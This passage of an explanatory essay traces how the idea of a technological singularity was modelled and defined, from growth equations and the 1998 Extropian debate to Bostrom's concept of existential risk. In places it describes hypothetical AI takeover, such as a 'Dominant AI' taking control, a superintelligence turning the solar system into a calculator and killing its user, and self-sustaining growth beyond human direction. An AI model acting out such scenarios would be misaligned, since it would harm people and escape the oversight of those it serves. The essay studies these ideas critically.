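None of the curves so far requires a thinking machine, but a 1985 model by Ray Solomonoff, a pioneer of the theory of machine learning, does. In the model, as Sandberg presents it, society spends a constant sum each year on AI, which adds to a fixed community of human computer scientists. As the combined community grows, the price of computing falls faster, so the same sum buys more AI. If computing power per dollar initially doubles every four years, the community becomes infinite less than five years after machines reach nearly human ability. If society spends a hundredth as much, this takes about twenty-one and a half years, which is less than five times as long, because most of the growth comes from the feedback between AI and cheaper computing.

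Kendiukhov (2020), in *A Finite-Time Technological Singularity Model With Artificial Intelligence Self-Improvement*, makes the feedback depend on intelligence alone, not on population or economic output. The paper distinguishes a weak singularity, when machine intelligence exceeds human intelligence, from a strong one, when machine intelligence approaches infinity in finite time.

The model has two stages. In the first, humans are the engineers, and because their intelligence does not change, AI improves exponentially. The second begins when AI equals its engineers and takes over their job. The engineer is now getting better too, so AI improves at a rate proportional to the square of its own level. In the earlier equation, φ changes from 1 to 2.

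Kendiukhov illustrates this with processor speed, assuming that it doubles every eighteen months and that human brains are a hundred times more powerful than the best computers of 2019. AI then matches human brains in about ten years and reaches infinity roughly two years later, around 2031. A gap ten times larger would delay this by less than five years. He treats twelve years as a lower bound, partly because a computer as powerful as a brain would not automatically be as intelligent.

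The step from the weak singularity to the strong one depends on how much a more intelligent engineer speeds up AI progress. If progress rises in direct proportion to the engineer's intelligence, the model has an infinity. If it rises only with the logarithm of intelligence, the model gives Kurzweil's double exponential and no infinity. Kendiukhov admits that we cannot tell from past growth which is right, because human engineers have stayed the same throughout. He suggests watching for a break in the exponential trend before AI reaches human level, since AI may help with its own design before then.

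Random setbacks can delay or prevent the explosion. In his simulations, growth that would have reached infinity in 25 periods without setbacks took from 25 to 200, and in some runs it never reached infinity. Large fluctuations can also make a hyperbolic curve look exponential, so a steady historical trend is weaker evidence against an approaching explosion than it seems.

Kendiukhov claims that a strong singularity would include every other kind, because a quantity that reaches infinity passes every threshold on the way. This is true of definitions that set a level of intelligence, but it does not follow for those based on the end of human control, because no level of intelligence in the model represents who is in control.

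After William Nordhaus tested the idea of a singularity against economic data, other economists took up similar questions. In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2017), Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones distinguish two types of growth explosion. In Type I, the growth rate rises without limit but output stays finite at every date, so there is no mathematical singularity. In Type II, output becomes infinite at a finite date, which is a strong singularity applied to the economy.

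A Type I explosion can follow if machines take over every task in the production of goods while technology continues to improve at a steady rate. Normally, a firm that keeps buying machines runs short of people to work them. Under full automation, however, machines can build and run more machines, and each improvement in technology makes them multiply faster. Growth then follows a double exponential, the same shape as Kurzweil's curve, but it results from automating production and doesn't require AI that does research.

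For a Type II explosion, machines have to take over research as well. Better technology then makes it possible to build more machines, which in turn improve technology. This feedback can produce an explosion even if existing knowledge makes new discoveries only slightly easier. If discoveries become harder as knowledge accumulates, the explosion may not happen. The philosopher David Thorstad is among those who doubt the growth assumptions behind an intelligence explosion.

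Aghion, Jones and Jones are cautious about both types, because some essential tasks may resist automation. Suppose a research project takes ten months, one of which a person must spend watching patients in a trial. If AI did all the other work instantly, the project would still take a month, so research of this kind could become at most ten times faster, however intelligent the AI became. Growth in an economy that relies on such tasks depends on the ones that improve most slowly.

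### Growth and extinction as separate variables

None of these models includes a variable for human survival, so their growth curves can reach infinity without any deaths. Charles Jones added one in *The AI Dilemma* (2024), which examines how long a society should use a technology that brings both rapid growth and a risk of extinction.

In his simplest example, each year of using AI raises consumption by 10 percent and carries a 1 percent chance of human extinction. Society can stop using AI at any time, after which consumption stays constant and the risk disappears. At the start, a year of life is worth about six times a person's annual consumption. As people become richer, they have more to lose and gain less from further consumption, so at some point another year of growth is no longer worth the risk.

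When that point comes depends on how quickly the benefit of extra consumption shrinks. If every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to well-being, society should use AI for 40 years, by which time consumption would be about 55 times higher and the chance of extinction by then would be about one in three. If each doubling adds only half as much as the one before, society should stop after four and a half years, with consumption up by 57 percent and a 4 percent chance of extinction. Both cases assume the same technology, yearly growth and yearly risk.

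The second assumption also limits what a finite-time singularity could be worth. If each doubling of consumption adds half as much value as the last, all the doublings add only a finite amount. On Jones's figures, a year of life at today's consumption is worth 6 units, and a year with infinite consumption would be worth 7. People offered infinite consumption at once should therefore refuse if the chance of extinction were above one in seven. That threshold would be lower if ordinary growth would otherwise have continued.

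Longer life changes the calculation much more than higher consumption does. Jones finds that if AI also lowered the ordinary death rate by curing diseases, people might reasonably accept a far greater existential risk, because they would be weighing the lives AI could save against the lives it could end.

Jones chooses both the growth rate and the risk as inputs, so his model cannot show whether faster growth makes extinction more likely. The model also keeps the yearly risk at 1 percent no matter how capable the AI becomes. Someone who believes that an intelligence explosion would be especially dangerous would have to make the risk rise with growth, and would need to justify that change with reasons other than the growth curve itself.

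## Attempts to separate or unify the definitions, from 1998 on

By the late 1990s "singularity" could mean an infinity on a growth curve, a runaway process or the arrival of superhuman minds, and people arguing about it often meant different things. Robin Hanson tried to focus the debate on one version, Vernor Vinge's. For *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*, he invited 34 people to comment on Vinge's idea. Thirteen did, and Vinge replied. The debate continued for two weeks in September 1998 on the email list of the Extropians, a movement that hoped to use technology to overcome human limits. In his opening message, *Singularity discussion has begun*, Hanson (1998) wrote that such conversations had rarely gone deep enough into any one topic to make much progress.

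### Three claims under one word

Nick Bostrom found at least three different claims in what people called the singularity:

- **Verticality:** technological progress becomes so fast that its curve is almost vertical.
- **Superintelligence:** someone creates minds that far surpass human ones.
- **Unpredictability:** nobody can know beforehand what the world will be like afterwards.

Vinge seemed to believe all three, but Bostrom could not tell whether all three were part of the definition. If the first two came true and the third did not, it was unclear whether there had been no singularity or whether there had been one that Vinge had described wrongly. Bostrom called this "a purely verbal question" but wanted an answer so that people would stop talking past one another.

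Bostrom objected to making Unpredictability part of the definition. It is a much stronger claim than the one most people would accept, that they know little about the distant future, because it rules out ever having such knowledge in advance. Anyone who believed it would have no reason to work for a good singularity over a bad one, since no present action would have foreseeable effects. Bostrom predicted that a superintelligence would probably spread through space in a growing sphere, at a substantial fraction of the speed of light. If several superintelligences competed, he thought, we could use economic theory to predict some of their behaviour. He also argued that because people will build the first one, they may be able to choose its values, which would indicate roughly what it would do with the world, though he granted that a serious mistake could give it values that nobody intended.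 These forecasts are bold, but his objection succeeds if even one of them is better than a guess.

A year earlier, in *Re: Black Goo*, Bostrom (1997) had replied to someone who defined the singularity as the point past which prediction becomes meaningless. He pointed out another problem, that this definition makes the singularity relative to the observer. If he found a way to make one meaningful forecast about what came after that point, the singularity would not occur for him, even if computing power was exploding around him. He suggested calling the version based on prediction "the horizon" and keeping "singularity" for the explosion itself.

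Hanson attacked the reasoning behind Unpredictability. Vinge had compared people trying to understand posthumans with goldfish trying to understand people. Hanson answered that goldfish fail because they lack the capacity for abstract thought that people have, and that groups of people already understand things no single member does. Vinge admitted he had no decisive reply, although his intuition still favoured the stronger claim.

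The physicist Michael Nielsen distinguished superintelligence from control. He used "Dominant AI" for a system that takes over every area in which humans care about being in charge. A superintelligent machine might have neither the desire nor the capacity to do this. Nielsen remarked that the physicist Richard Feynman "never ran for President", and that humans and bacteria can both claim to be the dominant species on Earth. He also thought that "unpredictable" should mean more than "uncertain". The result of the 1996 American presidential election was uncertain, for example, but the evidence beforehand strongly favoured Bill Clinton.

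### Whether smarter minds improve themselves ever faster

Hanson also questioned the mechanism. He described an engineer whose task is to make itself 1 percent smarter. If the task never gets harder, each success makes the next one quicker, and an engineer that needed a month for the first improvement would reach infinite intelligence after 101 months.

People usually make the easiest improvements first. Schools teach the most valuable ideas early, and later years add less to what a student can do. Factory workers improve quickly at a new job and then more slowly. Average scores on intelligence tests rose at a steady rate throughout the twentieth century. Computers had been making engineers more capable for decades, yet chips had kept improving at about the same pace because the engineers' "design tasks got harder".

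The chip industry is the best of these examples, since chips help to design chips. Good's argument needs the unstated premise that each improvement makes the next no harder, and the industry's history is evidence against it. Difficulty rose about as fast as ability, which gives steady exponential growth rather than a stall. As in Kendiukhov's model, the case in which the engineers themselves improve is untested.

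The philosopher Max More, a founder of the Extropian movement, doubted that human-level AI would lead quickly to superintelligence. He argued that humans already have human-level intelligence and have not worked out how to produce anything higher. A machine that thought at the same level but faster would still have to wait for the results of experiments. He also doubted that a superintelligence would transform the world within weeks, because it would need money and the cooperation of slower people and organisations. Businesses, for example, had used computers for decades before their productivity visibly improved. More expected "a Surge, not a Singularity", in which superintelligence would eventually arrive and progress would speed up.

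Vinge's most enthusiastic defender was Eliezer Yudkowsky, later a founder of MIRI. He thought Vinge was right but too abstract, and wrote that debate required "a specific model using challengeable assumptions" (quoted in Hanson 1998, *Re: Singularity: Human AI to superhuman*). Hanson said he would settle for agreement that Vinge had not supported his vision with a coherent analysis. Yudkowsky (1998) replied under the same heading that Vinge was busy and that a supporter's analysis should count too.

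In one of Yudkowsky's illustrations, computers take over computer research, and each doubling of their speed takes half as long as the last, as in the most optimistic version of Good's explosion. Hanson objected that doubling times had not shortened in proportion to the number of people working on computer hardware, though he asked whether anyone had figures. Yudkowsky replied that he had meant only to illustrate positive feedback, and that nothing justified assuming the pattern would continue forever.

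### Vinge's modest version

Near the end of the exchange, Vinge reduced his position to two claims in *Singularity: Vinge responds* (1998): that the creation of superhuman intelligence is plausible if technical progress continues, and that if such intelligence exists, progress will be "qualitatively less understandable" than past advances. He left everything else about the future open, including whether the takeoff would be hard or soft. He regarded Verticality as a plausible side effect of superintelligence. Extinction was compatible with his version of the singularity but not part of its definition, since he said that "it does not preclude side-effects such as the destruction of humanity".

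Vinge thought the most likely future was a very hard takeoff arising from a widely distributed computer system. He thought the second most likely was no singularity at all, because programmers would never learn to manage very complex software.

Hanson (1998) concluded in a reply the same day that Vinge seemed to mean only that "big changes will come when we get superhumans" by "singularity". In Hanson's reading, the concept did not include Vinge's dramatic views on how soon and how fast those changes would come, and Vinge would not elaborate on or defend those views.

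This summary leaves out Vinge's second claim, which could turn out to be false, since superhuman minds might explain their discoveries so well that people found progress easier to follow than before. But Hanson had already accepted the milder wording about understanding, and his real disagreement with Vinge was about timing. He thought most people would agree that artificial minds might transform the world beyond recognition over a billion years. Vinge expected this within a few decades, with the final transformation taking perhaps only a few years. Vinge was entitled to leave the date out of his definition, because a definition doesn't need one. Hanson was also right that the forecast was what made the idea startling, and that it needed an argument.

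A definition this modest is also easy to satisfy. The programmer Damien Sullivan argued that in this respect the singularity had already happened, because companies already achieve what no individual can grasp, such as the design of a Boeing 747. Vinge recalled an audience member at a 1982 AI conference who thought this version had happened centuries ago.

### Yudkowsky's three schools

In a 2007 post for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Yudkowsky sorted writers on the singularity into three schools, each with a core claim and a strong claim.

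| School | Core claim | Strong claim | Advocates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerating Change | Technological change feeds on itself, so the recent past is a poor guide to how much change is coming | Change follows smooth curves, so people can predict fairly precisely when AI and other technologies will arrive | Ray Kurzweil, John Smart |
| Event Horizon | Technology will soon improve on human intelligence, and the future will then be stranger than most science fiction | Predicting a superhuman mind requires being as smart as it is, so the future after that point is absolutely unpredictable | Vernor Vinge |
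| Intelligence Explosion | Intelligence produces technology, so technology that raises intelligence creates a feedback loop | Each improvement sets off more than one further improvement of similar size, and the process rapidly reaches superintelligence | I. J. Good, Eliezer Yudkowsky |

Yudkowsky argued that the schools' core claims support each other, but that their strong claims tend to conflict. He was annoyed by people who mashed the schools together into "Singularity paste".

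The core claims fit together. If technology accelerates, superhuman intelligence should arrive sooner, and superhuman intelligence should make technology accelerate further. But evidence for one claim may do little to support another. Hanson had pointed out in 1998 that progress sped up enormously over the past hundred thousand years while human brains ran no faster. That history supports Accelerating Change but provides little evidence about the Intelligence Explosion, which concerns what happens when the brains themselves improve.

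The strong claims conflict most clearly over whether progress follows a smooth curve or explodes. Kurzweil expects human-level AI in 2029 and uses a trend in computing power to date the Singularity to 2045. Under the strong version of the Intelligence Explosion, that trend could not continue through sixteen years of machines improving machines.

Forecasting from smooth curves conflicts with the absolute unpredictability of the Event Horizon view only when the forecast extends past the creation of superhuman minds. Yudkowsky's example is using Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, to predict the year 2099. A forecast that stops at the arrival of human-level AI is consistent with the Event Horizon view.

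Yudkowsky does not explain how the remaining pair conflict, but if the future after superhuman intelligence is absolutely unpredictable, nobody can predict that it will contain an intelligence explosion. His own example suggests a way to reconcile them. Only a player as good as Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, could predict its next move, but a much weaker player could predict that it would win. Similarly, people might foresee that a machine would become far more capable without foreseeing what it would do.

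The strong claims therefore conflict mainly because Yudkowsky words them so strongly. Vinge's 1993 essay combined milder versions of all three: a range of dates based on computer hardware, then a runaway process, then a world people could not understand.

Yudkowsky also complained that many definitions lack "separate premises and conclusions". An Extropian FAQ had defined the singularity as the time when technology develops fastest, just before it starts to slow down. He asked what made this moment interesting apart from its definition.

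A model that Sandberg describes supplies an answer. Suppose there are only finitely many useful facts to discover, and new ones become harder to find as fewer remain. Knowledge then follows an S-shaped curve, called a logistic curve:

dX/dt = r(K − X)X

X is what humanity knows, K is everything it could ever know, and r sets how fast knowledge grows. Growth is fastest when X is half of K, so if the premises are true, humanity will have learned half of what it can know at the moment of fastest progress, and later discoveries will take longer on average. This follows from the added premises, not from the definition alone.

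The demand is reasonable for a thesis but too strict for a term. "Existential risk" has a useful definition that contains no argument, and people can share it even if they disagree about every such risk.

Yudkowsky named a fourth meaning, "apocalyptism", which he disliked most. It is the idea that some crazy nerds expect "some kind of unspecified huge nerd thing" to happen. He wrote that people arrive at this idea by reading a blog post about a newspaper article about the singularity. The idea specifies no cause, mechanism or consequence, so no evidence could count for or against it. People who hold it can only laugh at it or be frightened by it.

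### Sandberg's nine meanings

Sandberg's 2010 overview divides the term more finely.

| Meaning | What happens | Proponents Sandberg names |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerating change | Technology grows exponentially or faster, and the economy and society change with it | Kurzweil, Smart |
| Self-improving technology | Better technology makes it quicker to develop still better technology | Flake |
| Intelligence explosion | Smarter systems improve themselves in a strong feedback loop | Good, Yudkowsky |
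| Emergence of superintelligence | Technology produces smarter-than-human intelligence | The Singularity Institute, later renamed MIRI |
| Prediction horizon | Rapid change or superhuman intelligence makes the future impossible to predict from present knowledge | Vinge |
| Phase transition | The world shifts to a new form of organisation, as when posthumans or AIs succeed humans | Teilhard de Chardin, Turchin, Heylighen |
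| Complexity disaster | Growing interconnection brings bigger payoffs but less stability, until a crisis changes how the system works | Sornette, West |
| Inflexion point | Growth in technology or the economy stops accelerating and begins to slow | The Extropian list, Modis |
| Infinite progress | The rate of progress in some field reaches infinity in a finite time | Few, if any |

Sandberg thought most uses of the term fell into three larger groups: accelerating change, the prediction horizon, and an intelligence explosion leading to superintelligence. He credited Bostrom with noticing this in 1998. The groups also match Yudkowsky's schools.

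Two people who choose the same row may still disagree. One may expect a single machine or small group to pull ahead, while the other expects a change across the whole economy. They may be thinking of different kinds of speed, from that of computers to the pace of historical change. They may also disagree about whether what matters is a moment or a long trend.

Some of the meanings exclude each other. For example, a quantity that follows a logistic curve has an inflexion point and can never reach infinity. Others often occur together but don't have to. Sandberg warned that people tend to treat things that are likely to happen in parallel as if one guaranteed the other.

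In his "linear takeover" model, based on a sketch by Yudkowsky, superintelligence emerges without any acceleration. Suppose human ability stays at 100 on some scale, while machine ability starts at 10 and rises by 3 every year. The machines match people after thirty years and are twice as able about thirty-three years later. People might still experience this as a sudden leap, because they notice small differences in intelligence near their own level much more than differences far below it. The first decades of progress would look like almost nothing to them.

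### A single composite definition

Amnon Eden, a computer scientist, tried to put the pieces back together. He and his colleagues had organised conference sessions on the singularity in 2009 and 2010, because they found it unclear which arguments the critics were attacking. In 2013 they published *Singularity Hypotheses*, a collection in which a short rebuttal follows each essay. Looking back on this work, Eden (2016), in *The Singularity Controversy*, concluded that every careful account of a singularity by the middle of this century has three features in common:

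- **Acceleration:** some quantity, such as intelligence, computing power per dollar or economic output, grows at an increasing rate.
- **Discontinuity:** human history reaches a turning point, which may last a few hours or several decades.
- **Superintelligence:** minds appear whose abilities are so far above human ones that intelligence tests no longer measure them usefully.

The 2013 definition had left out superintelligence, which Eden says was taken to be implied. Farming and industry both brought faster growth and a break with the past, so they could count as singularities if acceleration and discontinuity were enough. Explicitly requiring superintelligence excludes them, because neither involved it.

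The composite is most useful as a checklist for finding where people disagree. Eden applies it to the physicist Eric Chaisson, who measures evolution by the energy that flows each second through each gram of a star, an animal or a machine. Chaisson accepts that this flow accelerates and that something beyond human minds may come next, but he sees no reason to call that step more important on a cosmic scale than earlier ones. He therefore accepts acceleration and superintelligence but rejects discontinuity, as More had done for quite different reasons.

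The composite works less well as a description of what everyone means. For discontinuity, Eden quotes Ulam's report of von Neumann's remark and calls it the "canonical definition", although that passage doesn't mention superintelligence. The linear takeover involves superintelligence without acceleration. "Acceleration" is also too broad, since people who agree that something is accelerating may mean different quantities.

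Eden immediately divides the composite again. In what he calls the singularity of artificial superintelligence, software becomes smarter than people, and many accounts of it are frightening. In the singularity of posthuman superintelligence, people merge with technology and overcome disease, ageing and hunger. The same word, he writes, can therefore refer to either one of the greatest threats to humanity or its "most magnificent transcendence", and journalists often confuse the two.

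This division is based on who becomes superintelligent, not on whether the outcome is good or bad. Superintelligent machines might cure diseases, and a few enhanced people might rule everyone else. In the 1998 exchange, Sandberg had worried that if technology advances faster than it spreads, a small group of people who began as ordinary humans could become totally dominant.

Eden adds that popular culture has given the term another meaning, the robot uprising of the *Terminator* films. Nearly all serious writers on the subject reject this meaning and see the danger in machines that are indifferent to people. Eden complains that critics keep attacking the plots of films instead of addressing that danger.

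### The case for one concept

*Evolution, Future of AI, and Singularity* (2025) gives a simple reason for keeping a single concept. It argues that most definitions are compatible and stress different aspects of similar phenomena. They all involve a process in which improvements lead to further improvements. Sandberg also finds a common theme in Ulam and Good, who both describe a rapid change that challenges the present human condition.

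Using one word for several ideas is also convenient, because a newcomer can learn in one sentence what people expect and why they worry. *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), for example, describes the singularity as a sharp turn after superintelligence, from which point AI's development is "out of human control and hard to predict".

Both reasons depend on how closely the parts are connected. Suppose someone gives superintelligence a 60 percent chance this century. If it arrives, they think there is a 95 percent chance of accelerating progress, and if both happen, a 95 percent chance of a break in history. The chance of all three is then 54 percent, close to the chance of superintelligence alone, so little is lost by using one word for all three. Someone who puts the second and third figures at 70 and 50 percent gets only 21 percent. If that person debates only whether "the singularity"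 will happen, the debate will obscure the fact that they think superintelligence is almost three times as likely as all three together.

The difference affects arguments about risk. *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* sensibly argues that a risk with such a large impact deserves discussion even if the singularity is very unlikely. But one part of the singularity can be likely even if the full combination is not. The person who gives the combination a 21 percent chance still gives superintelligence 60 percent, and superintelligence could be dangerous without the other parts.

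### The case against merging

The parts of a combined definition need different evidence, as the possible readings of Clark's speech did. The best test of a prediction horizon is to make forecasts and see whether they fail. Combining the parts makes it tempting to collect evidence for whichever is easiest to measure and then announce that the whole definition has been met.

Recent definitions also combine different parts. *Making AI Inevitable* (2025), a historical study, describes the singularity as the point where exponential progress comes to resemble a vertical limit. It traces similar thinking to the historian Henry Adams, who in 1904 derived a "Law of Acceleration" from the growth of coal extraction. This definition concerns speed and does not mention control. *Artificial Intelligence as Monism* (2026) defines the singularity hypothesis as the claim that AI will reach a threshold of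 self-improvement beyond which its growth sustains itself and is "no longer subject to human direction". Proving that the growth sustains itself would not prove that humans can no longer direct it. For example, a forest can grow without anyone's help while a manager decides which trees to cut.

*Artificial Intelligence as Monism* is less concerned with the singularity than with people assuming too early that it has come. They might then hand important decisions to systems that are still limited and brittle. A combined concept makes this mistake easier, because people can take impressive ability in one area as evidence of the comprehensive intelligence that the word implies.

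*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) argues that social upheaval can even come before the technological singularity. It uses "social singularity" for a break in society that people cause because they expect the technological one. They might treat it as inevitable or act as if it had already started. Their reaction could then stop AI from advancing and prevent the singularity they expected. For example, governments might ban advanced AI after years of panic and unrest, so that the machines people feared are never built. A definition that requires both social upheaval and advanced AI would not cover this case.

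The complaint that the concept blocks inquiry is older than the 1998 exchange. In his 1997 message, Bostrom warned that defining the singularity by unpredictability could give people an excuse to close their minds, and he noted that the nanotechnology writer Eric Drexler had warned against it in a speech. Sandberg compared the claim that nobody can predict anything about the world after the singularity to religious believers ending a discussion with "It is the Will of God". During the exchange, Hanson added that many of Vinge's admirers rebuked anyone who tried to analyse that world. Vinge replied that he enjoyed such speculation, and that if the takeoff was soft it was "a matter of life and death" that people engage in it.

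Transpolitica's *What is the Singularity?* includes inherent unpredictability in its definition and defends that choice more directly. It argues that people can expect superintelligent beings to have ideas beyond present human understanding, and to bring profound change, without knowing what those ideas will be. People therefore have good reason to act before such beings exist. This answers the charge that unpredictability justifies doing nothing, but it only partly answers Bostrom. To decide what to do, people also need to know which actions make a good outcome more likely, and that takes some ability to predict. The defence therefore works if only the details are unpredictable, but not if everything is.

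### Critics who find the concept too vague

Other critics see the debate about definitions as a sign that the concept itself is flawed. In 2023 a philosopher posed a trilemma for anyone who believes that a technological singularity is likely soon. If the word is literal, it refers to an infinity that appears in equations but probably never in nature. If it is a metaphor for the results of exponential growth, the data support such growth no better than growth that levels off. If it is neither, the belief is meaningless. The philosopher concluded that researchers should drop the concept.

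The literal option is wider than this suggests. In his conference notes, *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005, September 2005*, Vinge explained the mathematical analogy as a place where "some regularity property is lost", and where nothing need become infinite. A V-shaped graph has such a place at its lowest point, where the line changes direction abruptly, though its height is finite everywhere.

The objection about data is stronger. Suppose two quantities start at 1 and initially grow by about 10 percent a year, but one grows exponentially and the other follows a logistic curve with a ceiling of 1,000. After twenty years they stand at 7.4 and 7.3. After a century the first has passed 22,000 and the second is still below 1,000. Early data therefore cannot distinguish the two curves, but they also cannot show that the ceiling lies below superhuman ability. The objection applies only to arguments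 from exponential growth, not to a linear takeover or a single invention that produced superintelligence without a preceding trend.

Bostrom's three claims are a good reply to the charge of meaninglessness. "Someone will create minds that far surpass human ones" is imprecise, but it has a meaning, and a future without such minds would make it false. The trilemma's author grants that superhuman machines might exist even if the singularity is nonsense, and that people could still plan for them. Dropping the word "singularity" would leave much the same questions that Bostrom wanted to ask separately.

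*Insidious Imaginaries* (Grba, 2025), a critical survey of speculation about AI, extends the charge of vagueness to AGI and superintelligence. Grba argues that because all these concepts are vague, they allow unfounded claims, whether alarming or utopian, which the technology industry exploits and the media spread. This is a reason to ask for definitions before accepting a forecast, though a vaguely worded claim can still be true.

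Grba defines the singularity as a point at which technological progress becomes so fast that human and machine intelligence merge in an "irreversible but benevolent co-evolution". This resembles Kurzweil's hopes, but Grba also attributes the idea to Vinge, who thought the singularity might end in human extinction. If benevolence is part of the definition, a superintelligence that killed everyone would not count as a singularity.

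## How existential risk became a separate concept, from 2002 on

In *Existential Risks* (2002), Nick Bostrom introduced the term "existential risk" and defined it as a risk, from any cause, whose bad outcome would either wipe out intelligent life that began on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential".

### The definition of 2002

Bostrom sorted risks by how many people they affect and how badly:

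| | Endurable | Terminal |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | Theft of a car | A fatal car crash |
| Local | A recession in one country | Genocide |
| Global | Thinning of the ozone layer | Existential risk |

A world war fought with conventional weapons would be global but endurable, because humanity could recover. An all-out nuclear war between the United States and Russia might be existential. A smaller nuclear war between India and Pakistan would not be existential, although it could be terminal for the cities it hit.

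Whether something counts as a risk depends on what people know at the time. Before the first atomic bomb test, some people feared that it would ignite the atmosphere. Physicists now know that this was impossible, but Bostrom still calls the test the first existential risk that humans created, because there was some chance of disaster given what people knew then. By the same reasoning, superintelligence can pose an existential risk even if nobody is sure that it is possible, though this doesn't establish how large the risk is.

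He divided existential disasters into four classes. Their names come partly from T. S. Eliot's line about the world ending with a whimper and partly from the title of a book about singularities in the theory of gravity.

- **Bangs:** intelligent life dies out in a sudden accident or act of destruction.
- **Crunches:** humans survive but can never become posthuman, meaning that they never gain much greater mental and physical abilities and much longer lives.
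- **Shrieks:** some form of posthumanity arrives, but it achieves only a small part of what was possible and desirable.
- **Whimpers:** a posthuman civilization gradually and irreversibly loses the things we value.

Bostrom ranked the bangs roughly by how likely he thought they were to cause extinction. Deliberate misuse of nanotechnology came first and nuclear war second. Badly programmed superintelligence was fourth, just ahead of an engineered virus, and natural disease and asteroids were further down. In his example of bad programming, someone asks a superintelligence to solve a mathematical problem, and it turns all the matter in the solar system into a calculating device, killing that person in the process.

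Bostrom's list of shrieks includes an intelligence explosion in which someone copies a human mind into a computer, and the copy repeatedly makes itself smarter until it can impose its wishes on everyone else. But Bostrom also thought that superintelligence could protect humanity from other dangers, and he wanted it to arrive before advanced nanotechnology.

### The revision of 2013

In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, Bostrom (2013) replaced "posthumanity" with "technological maturity", a level of productivity and control over nature close to the highest that is feasible. He also renamed the classes of existential risk. The new classes only approximately match the old ones, since some of the old "whimpers" now count as "flawed realizations".

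| Class | What happens | Example | Nearest class of 2002 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human extinction | Humanity dies out before technological maturity | A virus kills everyone | Bang |
| Permanent stagnation | Humanity survives but never reaches maturity | A stable world regime blocks new technology forever | Crunch |
| Flawed realization | Humanity reaches maturity in a way that wastes most of its potential and that nobody can put right | Machines without consciousness replace people | Shriek |
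| Subsequent ruination | Humanity reaches maturity with good prospects and later loses them | Hostile aliens conquer a flourishing civilization | Whimper |

"Humanity" here means intelligent life that began on Earth, whatever its species. If people changed themselves so much that they were no longer *Homo sapiens*, Bostrom writes, this "need not be in any sense a catastrophe". Vinge's best case, in which humans become their own successors, would therefore end the human era without being an existential catastrophe. The unconscious machines in the table would satisfy most definitions of the singularity if their economy grew explosively and their science passed all human understanding, but this would still be an existential catastrophe because nobody would exist to enjoy the results.

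The two concepts are still not fully independent in Bostrom's scheme. He expects a technologically mature civilization to be superintelligent or to have superintelligent advisers. If he is right, people who never created superintelligence would never reach maturity, and he would have to class their history as permanent stagnation even if they lived happily for a billion years. If the singularity is defined as the arrival of superintelligence, its failure ever to happen would then be an existential catastrophe. Someone who does not share this view of humanity's potential can reject that conclusion and still apply the concept of existential risk to extinction.

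Bostrom's reason for giving these risks their own category comes from the philosopher Derek Parfit, who compared peace, a war that kills 99 percent of people, and a war that kills everyone. Parfit thought the difference between the second and third was much greater than between the first and second, because only the third destroys the whole future. Bostrom calculates that if Earth can support a billion people at a time for another billion years, at least 10^16 lives are still to come. Lowering the risk of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point would then be worth 100 million lives. If only the eight billion people alive today were counted, the figure would be about 80.

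### Two retreats from the word "singularity"

In 1997 Bostrom wanted to keep "singularity" as the name for the intelligence explosion, but he gave the word up in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). He wrote that people had used it in too many senses and that it had acquired "an unholy (yet almost millenarian) aura" of technological utopia ("millenarian" describes the belief that a perfect age is coming). He preferred more precise terms, such as "intelligence explosion". Although he rejected the word, the book still discusses the possibility of an explosion at length.

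The Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, which Yudkowsky had founded in 2000, became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) for a different reason. In December 2012 its annual conference, the Singularity Summit, was acquired by Singularity University, a separate organisation that Ray Kurzweil had co-founded in 2008 to teach people about new technology. The institute agreed to change its own name "to avoid brand confusion". In its announcement, MIRI also said that researchers had advised it to choose a general name, because they could feel awkward working for an organisation that sounded too narrow or "partisan". It said its mission was still to ensure that smarter-than-human intelligence benefits society.

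Some supporters thought the word "Singularity" was no longer useful. *The Singularity Wars*, an essay by one of them, observes that the two organisations had almost nothing in common except that word. The university mostly dealt with the next generation of gadgets and inventions, which Yudkowsky called "technoyay", and its graduates said they had been "at Singularity last week". The essay concludes that it was "time to stop using the word". This is a supporter's opinion, and MIRI did not give it as a reason for the change.

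Around the same time, academics at Cambridge set up the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. Adopting the new term did not necessarily mean giving up earlier beliefs about the singularity. *Making AI Inevitable* finds that the singularity movement eventually fell out of fashion but has deeply influenced how many technical experts think about AGI. Several critics go further and argue that the singularity, AGI and existential risk still belong to one system of belief.

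### The comparison with religion

According to an essay published by the Social Science Research Council, predictions of AI doom and talk of the singularity share a pattern with ancient prophecies, in which chaos comes first and peace follows. The essay concludes that the warnings matter less for policy than as "an expression of repressed ancient anxieties".

The resemblance is clear, but the conclusion about policy does not follow from it. Nuclear war also resembles old prophecies of a world ending in fire, yet it is a real danger because governments have thousands of warheads. The comparison is strongest as an objection to what Yudkowsky called apocalyptism, which offers no mechanism that anyone could examine. Good's argument for an intelligence explosion has premises, so a critic has to show that one of them is false.

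The objection is more useful as a warning about bias. If people find a forecast convincing because it resembles a familiar story, they should trust their own sense of its plausibility less. Bostrom made this point himself in 2002, under the name "good-story bias". He noted that films seldom show humanity dying out without warning, because that would not be entertaining, and he thought a war between people and robots of roughly human intelligence was extremely unlikely. Correcting for this bias would make dramatic disasters seem less probable and dull ones more probable, and it might even raise the total estimated risk.

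### The TESCREAL argument

The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres made a more detailed case for treating the ideas together in a 2024 article in the journal *First Monday*. They call the system of belief "TESCREAL", after seven overlapping movements:

| Movement | Main idea |
|---|---|
| Transhumanism | People should use technology to enhance themselves radically |
| Extropianism | An early organised form of transhumanism, which hoped to overcome human limits |
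| Singularitarianism | Superhuman intelligence is coming, probably through an intelligence explosion |
| Cosmism | Intelligence should spread through space and remake the universe |
| Rationalism | People can learn to reason and decide much better |
| Effective altruism | People should use evidence and reason to do as much good as they can |
| Longtermism | Effects on the distant future are among the most important considerations in ethics |

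The acronym began as shorthand. Torres explains in Truthdig's *What's Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?* that the draft had become unmanageable because so many of the people in it belonged to several movements. Bostrom, for example, was a transhumanist who had taken part in the Extropian movement, expected a singularity and helped found longtermism.

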